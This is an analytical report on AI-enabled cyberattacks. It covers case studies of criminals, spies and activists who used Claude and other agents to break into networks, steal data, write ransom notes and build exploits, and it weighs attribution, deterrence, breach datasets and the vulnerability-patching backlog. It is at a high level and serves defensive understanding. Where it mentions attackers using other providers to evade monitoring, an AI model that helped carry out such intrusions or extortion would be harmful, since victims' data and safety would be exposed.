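One well-documented case is enough to establish that something is possible outside a laboratory. The Vapor Panda case shows that agents can work beyond simulated networks, because a real group used them inside at least nine real organisations. Striking cases cannot establish how common such attacks are, however many are reported.

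Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. Martin points out that it gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. Even a full list of detected cases would leave the total unknown. If a developer found five state operations, the total would be about ten if it detects half of them, but about 500 if it detects one in a hundred. Nobody outside the groups running these operations knows the detection rate, and it is probably lowest for the most careful spies.

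CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month was over. This nearly threefold growth is too large to dismiss, but the count has similar problems, because CrowdStrike sees mainly its own customers and its staff may have become better at recognising agents. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If so, it is no longer very informative to report that an attack involved AI, and investigators need to report what the AI did.

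The companies' motives also affect what they publish. A security company can use an alarming report to sell protection, while a developer may prefer not to disclose that spies use its product. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google and used to direct Russia policy at the US National Security Council, is more worried about silence, and Martin quotes him warning that companies will stop sharing such findings unless somebody encourages or requires them to. Press coverage that blames Anthropic for GTG-20006 could therefore make later cases harder to find, even if the number of attacks is rising.

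It is even harder to tell what would have happened without AI. Midnight Blizzard broke into several American government departments in 2020 without a language model, by tampering with software from the company SolarWinds. It would almost certainly have spied on Ukraine in 2026 even without Claude. AI may have let it attack more organisations or replace its tools sooner, but Anthropic had no similar group without AI to compare it with.

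Vapor Panda comes closer to a before-and-after comparison because CrowdStrike had followed the group before it adopted AI. The group's list of targets grew after it began using ARTEX. CrowdStrike thinks its mission stayed the same and that agents let a small team pursue more targets than it could have by hand. The group might also have received new orders or more staff. Still, recruitment alone would not easily explain a rise to more than 200 targets in 11 days, so some gain in scale is likely. There is much less evidence of a gain in depth, since the agents used familiar methods and the group had been breaking into well-defended organisations for years.

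## Case reports of criminal and hybrid operations

Criminals who extort their victims have to reveal themselves to get paid, so investigators can often establish what the attackers took and how quickly. This is harder with spies, who try to stay hidden for years. The evidence about extortion otherwise has the same weaknesses as the evidence about spying.

### Extortion with a coding agent

In the summer of 2025, a single criminal used Claude Code to steal data from organisations in several countries and extort them. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the operation, which the company calls GTG-2002, potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data Claude had copied, instead of locking files as a ransomware gang would.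 Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

Claude helped the criminal behind GTG-2002 break into networks, spread through them and copy data. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes that cited their finances and staff numbers. In GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported three months later, people decided what to steal. The criminal behind GTG-2002 left some of those decisions to Claude, perhaps because an extortionist can lower a demand that is too high, whereas a spy can't undo alerting a target.

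Jackson and colleagues describe this criminal as having limited skills, but Anthropic's account makes this less certain. The criminal had given Claude Code a file of preferred methods, which suggests some experience, although a beginner could have copied the file from someone else. Anthropic concluded that one person with AI can now have the impact of a criminal team. This is plausible in terms of the amount of work done, but Anthropic didn't report whether any victim paid, so we can't tell how much the criminal earned.

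### ShinyHunters

ShinyHunters is a loose criminal collective that steals large databases and threatens to leak them unless the owner pays. It was doing this years before AI agents could help. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described several suspected affiliates, which it tracks together as GTG-50014. They used different tools and seemed to work separately, but shared similar aims and followed similar steps.

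One affiliate broke into a company that provides online software to other businesses and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 access tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. An access token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who has one may not need the password. Anthropic says "AI agents performed nearly all of the work".

The affiliate collected more than 2,100 tokens in 34 hours, about one a minute, but seems to have found them in a single store of login sessions rather than by breaking into 40 companies in turn. Much of the scale came from choosing a victim that held other companies' data. Criminals could do this without AI agents. In 2023 the Clop gang stole data from more than two thousand organisations through a flaw in one file-transfer program, MOVEit.

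AI probably made more difference to the speed. In another attack, an affiliate went from one stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A skilled intruder who knew that kind of system might have been as fast. However, Anthropic found that the operators often didn't understand the systems they were in and left the details to the AI. The model helps people like that get further into a system, as well as move faster. Three hours also leaves defenders very little time, even at a company with security staff on duty all night.

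In one of the larger thefts, the affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and posted it on a public website to press the company to pay. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, though Anthropic doesn't say how many they copied. They also claimed they could control the charging current of car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but people who want a ransom have a reason to exaggerate.

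One affiliate claimed to have extorted two victims and also collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. Bug bounties are rewards meant for honest researchers who report security flaws. An outsider who saw only the bounty report would have no reason to suspect its author.

Anthropic argues that automation lowers the cost of each attack but leaves the likely reward about the same, which fits Murray and colleagues' estimates for ransomware against small companies. But more automation doesn't always mean more harm, since several of the most serious intrusions in Anthropic's report came from operations in which a person directed every step.

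### What Google found

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Several prominent criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computers, but the attacker still needed a valid password. Google warned the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

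Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which had tutorial-like explanations, a tidy textbook style and a severity score that the model seems to have invented. Google has high confidence that a model helped find and exploit the flaw, and doesn't think the model was Gemini.

The clues are much stronger evidence that AI wrote the code than that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. Google's case for AI discovery depends partly on the type of flaw. The developer had made a mistaken assumption about whom to trust. Older scanning tools tend to miss such mistakes because they don't make the program crash, while language models are better at noticing them. That makes AI discovery plausible, but human researchers also find flaws of this kind.

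Google wrote that it believed AI was involved in the exploit, but press accounts soon left out that uncertainty. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), for example, calls the exploit "the first confirmed case".

SiliconANGLE mainly covers the theft of login details in under six hours that ITPro also described. Google suspects that the attacker wanted money. After breaking into an organisation's cloud systems, the attacker built a set of agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions, then used them to steal thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. The agents fixed their own errors as they went. The six hours include both building and using the agents, but may not include the original break-in.

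CyberInsider reports that Google was struck by how quickly the agents combined familiar attack methods. Google also found a server that another operator had left exposed, with a working dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Many stolen credentials no longer work, and checking them by hand is tedious, so automation could make an old collection valuable again.

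Google's John Hultquist expects criminals to favour "attacks that are faster than we can respond to", according to SiliconANGLE. Speed helps criminals because they lose little if the victim discovers the theft after they have sold the data.

A group that Google calls UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, has spread harmful code through software that developers use to build AI products. Google reported that attackers who gained access this way tried to move into companies' wider networks, and in some cases to extort them. These attacks would belong in a count of AI-related crime because they show that AI products are attractive targets, but they don't show that a model gave the group new abilities.

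### Students with an interest in espionage

GTG-10007 is harder to classify. Anthropic calls it a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates at a Chinese university. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive security job at QiAnXin, another Chinese security company.

The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took students' personal data from an education-technology company, gained access to a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also ran thirteen AI agents on a schedule to collect public material on subjects such as military doctrine and American defence contracts. Anthropic thinks these subjects match the priorities of state intelligence.

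The group's agents searched security products and network equipment for vulnerabilities while its members were away. One automated process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed some flaws in a major security product in its own laboratory. It also built working exploits for several kinds of network equipment.

Anthropic doesn't say that a government directed or paid for any of this, and some of the evidence suggests it wasn't a state operation. The operators studied foreign governments, but all of their hands-on intrusions were against victims inside China. An intelligence service would have little reason to use students to break into a Chinese retailer. The students may have been practising, looking for money or building a portfolio to impress employers.

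The students could still be useful to the state. China's government buys hacking services from private companies. Documents leaked from one of them, i-Soon, in 2024 showed that it sold stolen foreign data to Chinese police and intelligence agencies. A student who finds a zero-day and later joins a contractor could bring it with them. Investigators would then have to decide whether the student's earlier work had been a hobby, a crime or an early part of a state programme, and the student might not know either.

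### A lone activist

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to target European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic calls this person GTG-50029 and found no sign of a team. The activist worked for a month, using AI access keys stolen from other customers.

Anthropic confirmed that the activist got inside at least 14 of the 42 targets it counted, or one in three. CrowdStrike confirmed activity at about 4% of Vapor Panda's targets. The difference doesn't mean the activist was more skilled, because Vapor Panda's targets included foreign ministries, while political groups and small publishers often run websites that nobody maintains. The two companies also saw different parts of the operations and may have counted success differently.

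The activist took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases. These included information on party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from children. About 140,000 records from a campaign-management company included people's political opinions. Claude also helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw, and the exploit worked on at least four websites.

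The activist's most harmful product may have been a search engine, published on the dark web, that combined the stolen data with tens of millions of records from earlier leaks, including national health identifiers. Anyone could use it to search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. Much of this information had already leaked, but a person's party membership, health number and contact details are far more dangerous together than in separate files.

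Building a search engine like this is ordinary software engineering, the work that coding agents do best. A test of hacking skill would miss that part of the harm. The activist might have broken into the same weak websites without AI, but would probably have needed several programmers, or many months, to make the data searchable by strangers.

### Fraudulent employees

North Korea has long sent workers into remote technology jobs under false identities, and much of their pay goes to the state and its weapons programmes. The American government warned companies about this in May 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, so the scheme did not depend on language models. The workers serve a state, but their motive is money and their main offence is fraud.

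Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes how a group it calls Jasper Sleet uses AI to get and keep these jobs. Workers invent identities, tailor applications to job advertisements, alter photographs and disguise their accents in interviews. Once hired, they use AI to translate messages, answer colleagues and write code. Many of their requests, such as for help replying to an email, are the same as those of honest employees, so an AI developer can't recognise the fraud from one such request and has to notice a pattern across accounts.

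Anthropic found that these workers used Claude mostly for normal technical work, with website development making up 61% of the activity and other programming 26%. Anthropic thinks the workers could not do basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without AI. If so, the uplift is very large, because without a model they would soon lose their jobs. But Anthropic sees only the tasks for which a worker asks for help, so a worker who wrote half of a program unaided would look as dependent in its records as one who wrote none of it.

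The number of known cases has grown quickly. Fortune's *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded* (2025) reports that CrowdStrike found the workers had got into more than 320 companies in twelve months, an increase of 220%, which implies about 100 the year before. CrowdStrike attributed most of the success to automation. Some of the increase may reflect more detection, since companies that had read the government's warnings were more likely to check their staff and call in an investigator.

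A fraudulent employee also has a legitimate login, and so doesn't have to break in as an outsider would. In *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers*, Chukwu (2026) argues that the scheme has grown from salary fraud into an insider threat. Chukwu's employer sells security services, but the risk is real, because a worker who is about to lose the job can copy the company's data before leaving.

Other North Korean operators combine crime with espionage more directly. In 2024 American prosecutors accused a member of Andariel, which security companies also call APT45, of using ransomware against hospitals and spending the proceeds on further spying. In May 2026 Google reported that APT45 had sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits. The group could use an exploit from that work for ransomware or espionage.

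### Sophistication as a clue

*AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) explains that investigators have for decades treated a sophisticated operation as a sign of a state and a crude one as a sign of amateurs. They reasoned that building custom tools, researching vulnerabilities and sorting huge amounts of stolen data required a skilled team, and that few organisations other than governments would pay one for long.

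Anthropic argues that this reasoning no longer works because a model can do much of that labour for anyone. The Russian group GTG-20006, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the French-speaking activist all built their own tools and used agents to attack many organisations. Several attackers also used agent frameworks that anyone can download, so a well-organised attack may show only that the attacker had the right software. Anthropic concludes that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation" and that intent now distinguishes states from other attackers.

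The effect on an investigation can be calculated with Bayes' rule, which shows how far a clue should change somebody's mind:

odds after the clue = odds before × (how often states show it ÷ how often others show it)

An invented example shows how sophistication can lose most of its value as a clue that a state is responsible, even if state attacks are still more sophisticated on average. An investigator sees 1,000 attacks, 100 of them by states. If 60% of the state attacks and 2% of the others are sophisticated, there are 60 sophisticated attacks by states and 18 by others, so a sophisticated attack has a 77% chance of coming from a state. If AI raises the share among the others to 30%, 270 of them are sophisticated and the chance falls to 18%.

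Other clues can make up for the loss. If the attackers also took only embassy mail, and states do this 20 times as often as others, the odds of a state attacker rise from 2:9 to 40:9, and the probability returns to 82%. This assumes that the two clues are independent.

Long before AI, investigators could mistake a sophisticated attack for the work of a state. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, somebody broke into a series of American military computers. Officials thought the attacks were unusually well organised and suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them.

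Anthropic's claim may also be too broad, since it combines several kinds of sophistication. Its cases show small groups matching states in speed, number of victims and toolmaking, but not in staying hidden in a well-defended network for years. Anthropic could also report only the cases it had caught. Irregular's tests found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. For now, patience and stealth are probably better signs that a state is behind an attack than a large number of victims or a clever exploit.

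### How investigators still identified these attackers

The cases that support Anthropic's argument also limit it, because investigators learned a good deal about who was behind them.

| Case | What pointed to the operators | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | Ransom demands | Who the person was |
| GTG-50014 | Ransom demands, aliases, one operator's use of French, exposed servers | How closely the affiliates worked with the wider collective |
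| GTG-10007 | Language, probable location, studies and job interviews | Whether a government directed or paid for the work |
| GTG-50029 | Language, political targets, publication of the data | Whether the activist worked for anybody else |
| North Korean workers | False identities that shared photographs | How many others remain undetected |
| exploit_agent | Russian comments in the code | Group, motive and sponsor |

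The attackers' own mistakes helped investigators a lot. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed a server's address and left several access keys where others could find them. Jasper Sleet sometimes used the same AI-generated photograph for several supposed job applicants. AI could help attackers avoid such mistakes, but so far it has also let careless people run larger operations, which gives them more chances to make mistakes.

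Much of the other evidence came from Anthropic's records, which most investigators don't have, of what the attackers asked Claude to do. An investigator who examined only the retailer's servers would have had little chance of learning that an attacker was a student with a job interview.

Google's evidence on exploit_agent, the automated system it described in November, is closer to what investigators have when they lack such records. Besides the Russian comments and the French data, Otto mentions a script for removing backdoors left by rival attackers. The script is consistent with criminals competing for the same victims, but a spy would also want sole access to a network.

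These cases are also limited evidence that attribution still works, because companies are more likely to publish an investigation that reached an answer. If Anthropic had found twenty other operations that it could not attribute, they would probably not have appeared in its report.

Every remaining clue to who is behind an attack can mislead. Stolen drone designs are good evidence of spying, but stolen airline passenger records are poor evidence because thieves want them too. A ransom demand suggests a criminal, but the state-sponsored NotPetya malware also displayed one. Attackers who work from a victim's cloud account, or use a stolen key to an AI service, make their activity look like somebody else's.

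Language may be losing its value as a clue to who is behind an attack faster than other evidence. Spelling mistakes and awkward phrases used to reveal a writer's mother tongue, but a model removes them. It can also write code comments in the language of whichever country the attacker wants to blame. Russian officers planted false clues pointing to North Korea in the software that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics, so planting false clues doesn't require AI. But it used to take some care, and a criminal can now get fluent Korean comments with almost no effort.

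It is also harder now for investigators to dismiss an unlikely culprit. In 2016, someone using the name Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker who had broken into the US Democratic Party's computers. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. GTG-50029 makes it much more believable that one motivated person could carry out such a break-in alone, which gives states a better cover story.

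### Deterrence and response

Governments deter attacks partly by threatening to punish the attackers, which requires identifying them. Suppose a group expects to gain $2 million from an attack and would lose $5 million if a government identified and punished it. With a 50% chance of punishment, its expected loss is $2.5 million, so the attack isn't worth it. If the chance falls to 30%, the expected loss falls to $1.5 million, and the group can expect a profit.

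Weaker attribution would probably help states, and contractors who want to travel abroad, more than it would help ransomware gangs in countries that protect them. Those gangs already have little to fear from foreign police, even when the police know their members' names. A government has more to lose from being identified, since other governments can expel its diplomats, impose sanctions or retaliate.

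A government that doesn't know who is responsible doesn't know how to respond. It would normally leave a theft by a gang to the police, but might answer the same theft by a foreign intelligence service with sanctions or a cyberattack of its own. More attackers go unpunished if it waits for stronger proof, but it may punish the wrong country if it acts on weaker proof. In 1998, American officials had time to discover that the intruders were teenagers, but they might not have had it if the intrusions had caused serious damage during a war.

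Hybrid actors make it harder to assign responsibility because identifying the attackers may not show whether a state was behind the attack. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for private people's actions only if it instructs, directs or controls them, or later adopts their actions as its own. Police could identify both students in GTG-10007 and still be unable to show that China's government had asked them for anything. Other governments could press China for failing to stop the students, but that is a weaker accusation than ordering the attack.

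Whether an attacker is a criminal or a state also matters to companies financially. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers' cyber policies to exclude some losses from state-backed attacks, so a victim's payout could depend on whether the attacker was a gang or an intelligence service. An employer that has paid a fraudulent worker may have broken sanctions if the worker was North Korean, but not if the worker was an ordinary impostor.

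A company can cut off an intruder, cancel stolen credentials and restore its systems without knowing who attacked it. This is the most urgent work, and it usually has to happen long before governments name a culprit. A ShinyHunters affiliate took over a victim's cloud systems in three hours, whereas the United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya about eight months after the attack.

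Governments may have to rely more on AI developers when they accuse another state of an attack, because developers' records can show what an attacker wanted and which language they worked in. Those records belong to private companies and contain customers' conversations. A government that bases an accusation on them would have to publish enough to convince its allies, or ask them to trust a company whose product the attackers had used.

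## What large datasets show

Larger datasets are better than case reports for finding out whether more attackers are using AI and whether attacks are causing more harm overall. These datasets cover hundreds of attackers, thousands of breaches and every publicly recorded software flaw.

### 832 banned accounts

In Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had found these accounts. The study left out other accounts banned in the same period that lacked enough detail to classify, so the 832 aren't a random sample even of the attackers Anthropic caught.

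The study summarised what each account had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims, such as getting in or avoiding detection. The study recorded 13,873 matches, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100, which is the sum of three parts:

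risk score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

Threat covers the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Guru and colleagues use "vulnerability" to mean how much the model could help with the requested harm and how the attacker reached the model, rather than a flaw in software. Access through a coding agent scores more points than access through a chatbot. Impact covers actual or potential consequences.

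Risk formulas usually multiply their parts, because an attack that cannot succeed does no damage, however bad its intended effects. Guru and colleagues add them instead, to find accounts that deserve attention even when one part is missing or unclear. If somebody uses Claude to write working malware but Anthropic finds no victim, the account might get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. Multiplying these would give zero, while adding them gives 60, which is more useful for deciding which accounts to investigate.

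The score therefore doesn't measure the probability of success, so an account with 60 points isn't 60% likely to break into its target, or twice as likely as an account with 30. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, scored the maximum of 100, although Anthropic confirmed successful intrusions at only a few of the group's targets.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the next six. Nearly all of these accounts probably scored medium. Anthropic gave Verizon a slightly smaller version of the dataset, with 793 accounts, and Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) puts fewer than 1% of them, or at most seven, in the high or critical categories.

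Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare. About 67% of the 832 accounts used it to write malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to spread inside a network. Attackers may have used other tools for that step, or done it by hand. Models weren't necessarily bad at this step, since an agent helped most of Yu and colleagues' volunteers get past the outermost machines.

The 54 accounts scored about ten points higher on average than the rest, and Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high-risk attacker. But some of this difference probably comes from the scoring method, which adds points for consequences. Moving through a victim's network has more serious consequences than writing a program that nobody has used yet.

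Attackers' skill was a poor guide to the rest of their score. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the total, so that they weren't comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of r = 0.28 between skill and the remaining parts, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for only about 8% of the variation in the other parts (0.28 squared). The least skilled attackers also used almost as many techniques as the most skilled, about 16 on average compared with 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

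This is weaker evidence against the importance of skill than it seems. Claude graded each attacker's skill from their requests and tools, and grading errors make a correlation look smaller. For example, a novice who pastes in an expert's instructions may look skilled. The rest of the score measures how worrying someone's use of Claude was, not whether their attacks worked. Skilled attackers could still succeed far more often than novices, as Tang and colleagues found when both groups used AI in a hacking contest.

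### How better detection could produce the same rise

Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for riskier work, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. In principle, it could explain all of it. Suppose 1,500 people misuse a model in each half-year, and 500 of them are medium risk or higher. In the first half-year, the developer catches a fifth of these riskier users and a fifth of the others. It then gets better at recognising only the riskier users.

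| Invented case | Riskier users caught | Low-risk users caught | Riskier share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 100 of 500 | 200 of 1,000 | 33% |
| Second half | 250 of 500 | 200 of 1,000 | 56% |

The shares in the example are nearly the same as Anthropic's, although nobody in it has changed their behaviour. Anthropic has since expanded its detection of the techniques associated with high scores, which could raise the share again in later studies.

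The choice of accounts could have a similar effect. An agent working for hours leaves more evidence than a few questions to a chatbot. If more attackers started to use agents during the year, more of the riskier accounts would have had enough detail to enter the study. The score also depends partly on what the model can do, so an attacker who made the same request to a newer, more capable model could get a higher score. The danger would have grown even though the attacker was no more ambitious.

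Some evidence suggests a real change in behaviour. Use of Claude to look for user accounts inside a victim's network rose 8.9% between the two halves of the year, while use for phishing fell 8.6%. But changes in how cases were detected and selected also affect these figures, and the most common techniques hardly changed over the year. Case reports from the same period describe attackers moving from asking for advice to using agents, so some real increase is likely. Anthropic could estimate its size by running its newer detection methods on records from the first half, if it still has them.

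The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's dataset therefore probably understates what the most capable attackers do with AI.

### What Verizon found in breaches

A report by Verizon, the American telecommunications company, starts from victims instead of attackers. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches in 145 countries, using information from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and companies that investigate attacks. The breaches took place between November 2024 and October 2025, at least five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

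Verizon's analysis of how attackers use AI relied on Anthropic's accounts, so it doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's results. Verizon compared what the attackers asked for with existing malware. For the median request, 55 known malicious programs already used the same technique, and fewer than 2.5% of requests involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating and scaling methods that defenders already knew how to detect. However, the comparison could not reveal a completely new technique, because the ATT&CK catalog lists only known ones.

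Verizon also found that when attackers used AI to help them get into networks, 44% of the techniques were phishing. But phishing started 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that better-written emails may not have fooled more employees at the organisations in its data. This is plausible, but the number of breaches that began with phishing could still have grown if other breaches grew at the same rate.

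The share of breaches that began with a software flaw changed the most, rising from 20% to 31% and overtaking the share that began with stolen credentials. In its press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon links this rise to AI, saying attackers are using it to cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. But the rise alone doesn't show that AI caused it. Verizon had also begun to collect more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, and one campaign against a popular program can add hundreds of breaches that all began with the same flaw.

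### A steady share of a larger total

Publicly known flaws usually receive an identifier in an international list called CVE. In 2026 the list grew faster than ever. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). By another count, there were 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the new entries to people searching for flaws with AI. Some of the growth occurred because more organisations can now issue identifiers, so more flaws receive one, according to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation.

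VulnCheck says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, the number that attackers exploit has also doubled.

| Period | Flaws published | Share exploited | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48,150 | 1.4% | about 670 |
| 2026, to 13 November | 100,222 | 1.4% | about 1,400 |

Defenders would then have twice as many dangerous flaws to deal with and twice as many harmless ones to rule out.

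VulnCheck's own counts suggest that the real increase was smaller. Its *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) gives 884 known exploited vulnerabilities for 2025, closer to 1.8% of that year's total. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose 45%. The ratio of exploited to published flaws was as high as 2.7% in late 2023, so it has been steady only recently.

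The figure of 1,400 new flaws exploited by November is also doubtful. Zero Day Clock combines several catalogues, including VulnCheck's, and listed 674 in the first eight months of the year. To reach 1,400 by mid-November, the catalogues would have had to add more in about ten weeks than in the previous eight months. The 1.4% matches Garrity's figure for the first half of the year and may be out of date.

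Google found faster growth, counting 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026). If that pace continued, the annual total would rise by about two-thirds. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites Google for an increase of almost 100% in exploitation. Google's catalogue is much smaller than VulnCheck's, so the two companies probably use different standards of evidence. Both found an increase, but neither figure is precise enough to show how much AI contributed.

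VulnCheck calculates the 1.4% figure by dividing the number of flaws that became known as exploited in a period by the number published in it. Many of the exploited flaws are older, so the figure is not the chance that attackers will exploit a newly published flaw. Of the flaws published in 2025, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 422 that year, or about 1%, according to CyberScoop. That percentage will rise as attackers exploit more of them. Many of the flaws published in 2026 may likewise not be exploited until 2027.

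Flaws that people found with AI do not seem unusually dangerous so far. Garrity identified 1,061 of them and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%. The list also includes only reported flaws, so it leaves out any that an attacker found with AI and kept secret. Those flaws won't be listed until a victim or investigator discovers the attack, and even then the entry may not mention AI.

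### Why finding outruns fixing

Much of the increase in published flaws comes from defenders looking for them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Oracle fixed 1,449 in July, compared with 309 a year earlier (Olivier, *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier*, 2026). These are good signs if the companies are removing flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. But Wilson warns that the number of fixes is a misleading measure because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others (*Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, 2026). Fixing one flaw in an internet-facing program may prevent more attacks than fixing a hundred obscure ones.

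Large companies can assign hundreds of engineers to fixing flaws, but many other software makers can't. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find, partly through its Project Glasswing partnership. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

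The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks in the ledger. By 9 November VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 entries in the CVE list, about twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed. Maintainers often publish a flaw only once a fix is ready, so some of the ledger may be out of date. But 442 is still less than a tenth of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

The gap exists because AI speeds up the search for flaws more than the work that follows. A developer can run a thousand copies of a model on a thousand programs at once. Someone then has to confirm that each reported flaw is real, change the code and check that the change hasn't broken anything. For widely used free software, that person may be a volunteer. Suppose a project gets 10 valid reports a month and can fix 10. AI then raises the reports to 30 and helps the volunteers fix 15. They work 50% faster, but their backlog grows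 by 15 a month and reaches 180 after a year.

AI could eventually do much more of the repair work, but Compagna's tests of Claude Fable 5's repairs suggest that people will have to review them for now. Fixing code was already slow before the surge. Verizon found that even companies with mature development processes typically took six to seven months to fix half the flaws in the most common categories.

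Customers then have to install the fixes, and they were already falling behind in 2025. The US government keeps a list of security flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws they had, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the number of listed flaws a typical organisation had to fix rose from 11 to 16.

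Verizon counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. By this measure, organisations fixed 63.7 million cases before the flaw reached the government's list, 30% more than in 2024. But the total number of cases grew faster, so the share fixed this early fell from 17% to 12%. Verizon also found that 60 to 70% of listed flaws were still open a week after detection, regardless of the year or how good an organisation's security was. Organisations may not be able to go much faster, because they have to test a fix and sometimes shut down important systems to install it.

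Publishing a fix can also help attackers. They can compare the program before and after the update to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Google thinks AI may be making this easier, and attributes the rise in exploitation in 2026 more to rapid attacks on known flaws than to a surge in zero-days. Each of Microsoft's 1,400 fixes may therefore increase the danger to customers who don't install it.

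Attackers seem to be getting faster, though by less than Verizon's press release suggests. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, but the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200 per half-year. Nearly a quarter of the exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day of publication, so installing fixes faster would not have stopped the earliest attacks on them.

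The 4,866 unfixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger may do no harm if maintainers fix them before attackers find them. But attackers with a similar model can search the same programs, and they need only one flaw they can exploit. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expects AI to help defenders if they deploy it quickly, but sees a significant risk that attackers will move faster during the transition.

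### What data on losses would have to include

Counts of accounts, breaches and flaws don't measure what victims lose. A flaw in a widely used program may lead to thousands of thefts while another may affect one small website, but each counts as one exploited flaw.

Figures on losses are hard to interpret. IBM's 2026 study of data breaches found that attackers used AI in one in four, up 56% from the year before, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). The average cost of a breach rose from $4.99 million to $6 million. If breaches without AI still cost $4.99 million, those with AI would have to cost about $9 million on average to explain the whole increase. They might, but wages, legal costs or a few very large breaches could also have raised the average. Investigators may also look harder for AI after an expensive breach, which would make AI attacks seem costlier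 than they are.

Verizon, however, found that the median ransomware payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875 and that 69% of victims didn't pay. But a ransom is only part of the cost, and total losses can rise while the typical payment falls if gangs attack more victims or choose smaller ones.

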